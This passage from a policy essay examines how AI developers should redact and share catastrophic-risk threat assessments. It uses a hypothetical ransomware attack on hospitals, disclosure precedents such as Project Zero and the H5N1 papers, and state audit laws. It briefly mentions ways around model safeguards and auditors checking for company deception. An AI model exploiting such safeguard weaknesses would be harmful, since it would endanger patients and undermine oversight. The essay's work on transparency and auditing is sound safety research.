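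Details that are harmless on their own can identify a target when a reader combines them. If 400 hospital networks in a country share a records system, saying that the target uses that system doesn't single out any of them. But if the assessment also says that the target has six hospitals and serves a rural region, perhaps only three networks fit. An assessor can test the public version by counting how many organisations match its description of the target.

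Some facts about defences are worth publishing because they discourage attacks. A group that wants a ransom may leave hospitals alone if it learns that they can work offline for two weeks. The hospitals can announce this without explaining how they do it.

### Two precedents

Software engineers have long had to decide when to publish dangerous facts. Under coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and waits an agreed period before publishing. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days. The delay gives the maker time to prepare a fix, and the deadline stops it from ignoring the problem.

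The European Commission's code borrows the idea for independent researchers who test AI models. A developer may not block or delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, unless a longer period is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. The exception is sensible, but it applies to the most alarming findings, which a developer may also most want to keep quiet, and the code names no one other than the developer to decide whether it applies.

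Coordinated disclosure works best when one party can fix the flaw and distribute the fix. The login page's maker can do both, but no vendor can issue a fix for the hospitals' failure to rehearse working offline, which may take months to correct. A fix from the developer of an open-weight model would not reach copies already downloaded. A way around safeguards may also work on several companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed.

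Biologists faced a harder case in 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. That December, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Supporters of full publication replied that the details would help scientists recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses.

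Officials tried to find a way to give the full papers only to scientists who needed them, but found no workable system in time. In March 2012, the board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within three months. The dispute also led the US government to adopt a policy for reviewing such research before a finished paper reaches a journal.

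Secrecy made the virus seem more dangerous than it was. Many people believed that ferrets died when they caught it through the air, until Fouchier made clear that they did not. Withholding an assessment can therefore lead the public to overestimate a risk as well as underestimate it.

In the H5N1 dispute, the scientists wanted to publish and officials urged restraint. AI developers often have commercial reasons to withhold, so someone may need to push them to publish. Developers also post their own reports, so no journal editor can insist on a review first. A model's abilities and safeguards may also change several times a year, whereas a virus paper describes one finished experiment.

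### The case against secrecy

Redaction can hide weak reasoning. Suppose a developer publishes the sentence "Experts judged the added risk to be small" and removes the next two pages for public safety. Those pages might describe a careful trial or one employee's opinion. DHS's 2006 bioterrorism model looked impressive until outside reviewers found mathematical mistakes in it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information about AI systems rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test or whether somebody softened a negative finding.

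Secrecy also prevents comparison. Zhang could see that Anthropic and Microsoft classify the same science graduate differently only because both companies published their wording. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* supports its scores with quotations from the frameworks, so that companies and outsiders can check the scores. It also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. If one company publishes a detailed threshold, its competitors can less easily claim that such detail is impractical.

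Defenders lose information too, as Kevin Beaumont complained when Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002 without technical traces.

The state laws partly address this objection. A developer that removes text must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. All three laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A notice in the hospital assessment could say, "We removed the names of two software products. Our estimates of harm and likelihood do not depend on them." This would be more useful than "Removed for security reasons" because readers would know they could judge the argument without the missing names.

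Developers could also agree never to redact certain entries. If every public version gave the actor's class, the harm, the date of the baseline and the assessor's confidence, outsiders could compare companies on these points without seeing any software flaws.

### Auditors with full access

An outside auditor can check the text removed before publication on the public's behalf. Lawmakers in both California and New York considered requiring such audits. A mid-2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required them annually, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that neither state's final law included them. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) consider Illinois's annual audit requirement a significant step beyond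 the other two laws in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

The Illinois auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes or copies. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the audit's result. After the audit, the developer publishes the report with redactions and sends the redacted copy to the state.

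The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which does not require a description of threat actors, so a framework that names no attacker could pass. Illinois's emergency agency and Attorney General have less access than the auditor, because they have a right only to the redacted audit report. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, receives the full Model Report, so its staff can check the reasoning if they have the time and expertise.

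Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go beyond checking compliance, using private records and staff interviews to test a company's safety claims and compare its practices with industry standards. They describe four levels of assurance, from the best current practice to a level at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so a favourable audit today still depends partly on what the company chooses to tell the auditor. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that test AI systems and might gain business from the proposal, though this does not make the argument wrong.

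An audit can also go out of date within days if the company changes the model. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each conclusion be published with its assumptions and lapse when one of them no longer holds. For the hospital specification, one assumption is that the group uses an ordinary account with safeguards in force. If somebody stole the model and put it online, the conclusion would lapse that day.

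### Three versions of the hospital specification

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full audit reports to company boards and some regulators, and summaries or redacted versions to everyone else. A threat specification needs a further version for the people who run the target, because they can fix weaknesses that neither the developer nor the regulator controls. For the hospitals, the three versions might look like this:

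| Entry | Public | Regulator and auditor | The six hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Extortion group of about ten experienced people | Also the six capacity ratings and the evidence for them | Also signs that such a group has entered the network |
| Intent | To collect a ransom | Also evidence on how far such groups will endanger patients | Same as public |
| Access to AI | Ordinary paid account, safeguards in force | Also known safeguard weaknesses and results of account checks | Same as public |
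| Target | A regional hospital network with shared records | Also the number of similar networks and their shared suppliers | Their own records system and what depends on it |
| Vulnerability | Outdated software; no practice in working offline | Also how common each weakness is | Dated list of flaws, including the login page, with fixes |
| Harm | Emergency departments closed for two weeks; about ten deaths | Also the calculation and its assumptions | Also which services would fail first |
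| Baseline | What such groups could do before the model's release | Also full test results, including the steps where the model helped most | Same as public |
| Time frame and confidence | Twelve months; low, because nobody has run a suitable trial | Also the results that would change the judgement | Also a date for each repair |

The regulator's version of an assessment and the public version differ in detail but must be consistent about the risk. If the regulator reads that the chance of a successful attack is 6% and the public reads that it is "negligible", the public version is misleading, whatever the reason for the difference.

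The hospitals do not need the safeguard weaknesses, because they cannot repair them. The regulator can judge most of the argument without the list of flaws in the login page. Leaving out these details matters because every extra copy of them might leak. If five organisations each had an independent 2% chance of leaking a document this year, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10% (1 − 0.98⁵).

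None of the four sets of rules requires a developer to send a version to the hospitals. A developer usually could not anyway, because it does not know which hospitals run outdated software or have never rehearsed. A health ministry or CISA is more likely to know, and could combine the developer's account of the attacker with its own records of weaknesses. The state laws let officials pass incident reports to other public bodies, but a privately run hospital would depend on one of those bodies to warn it.
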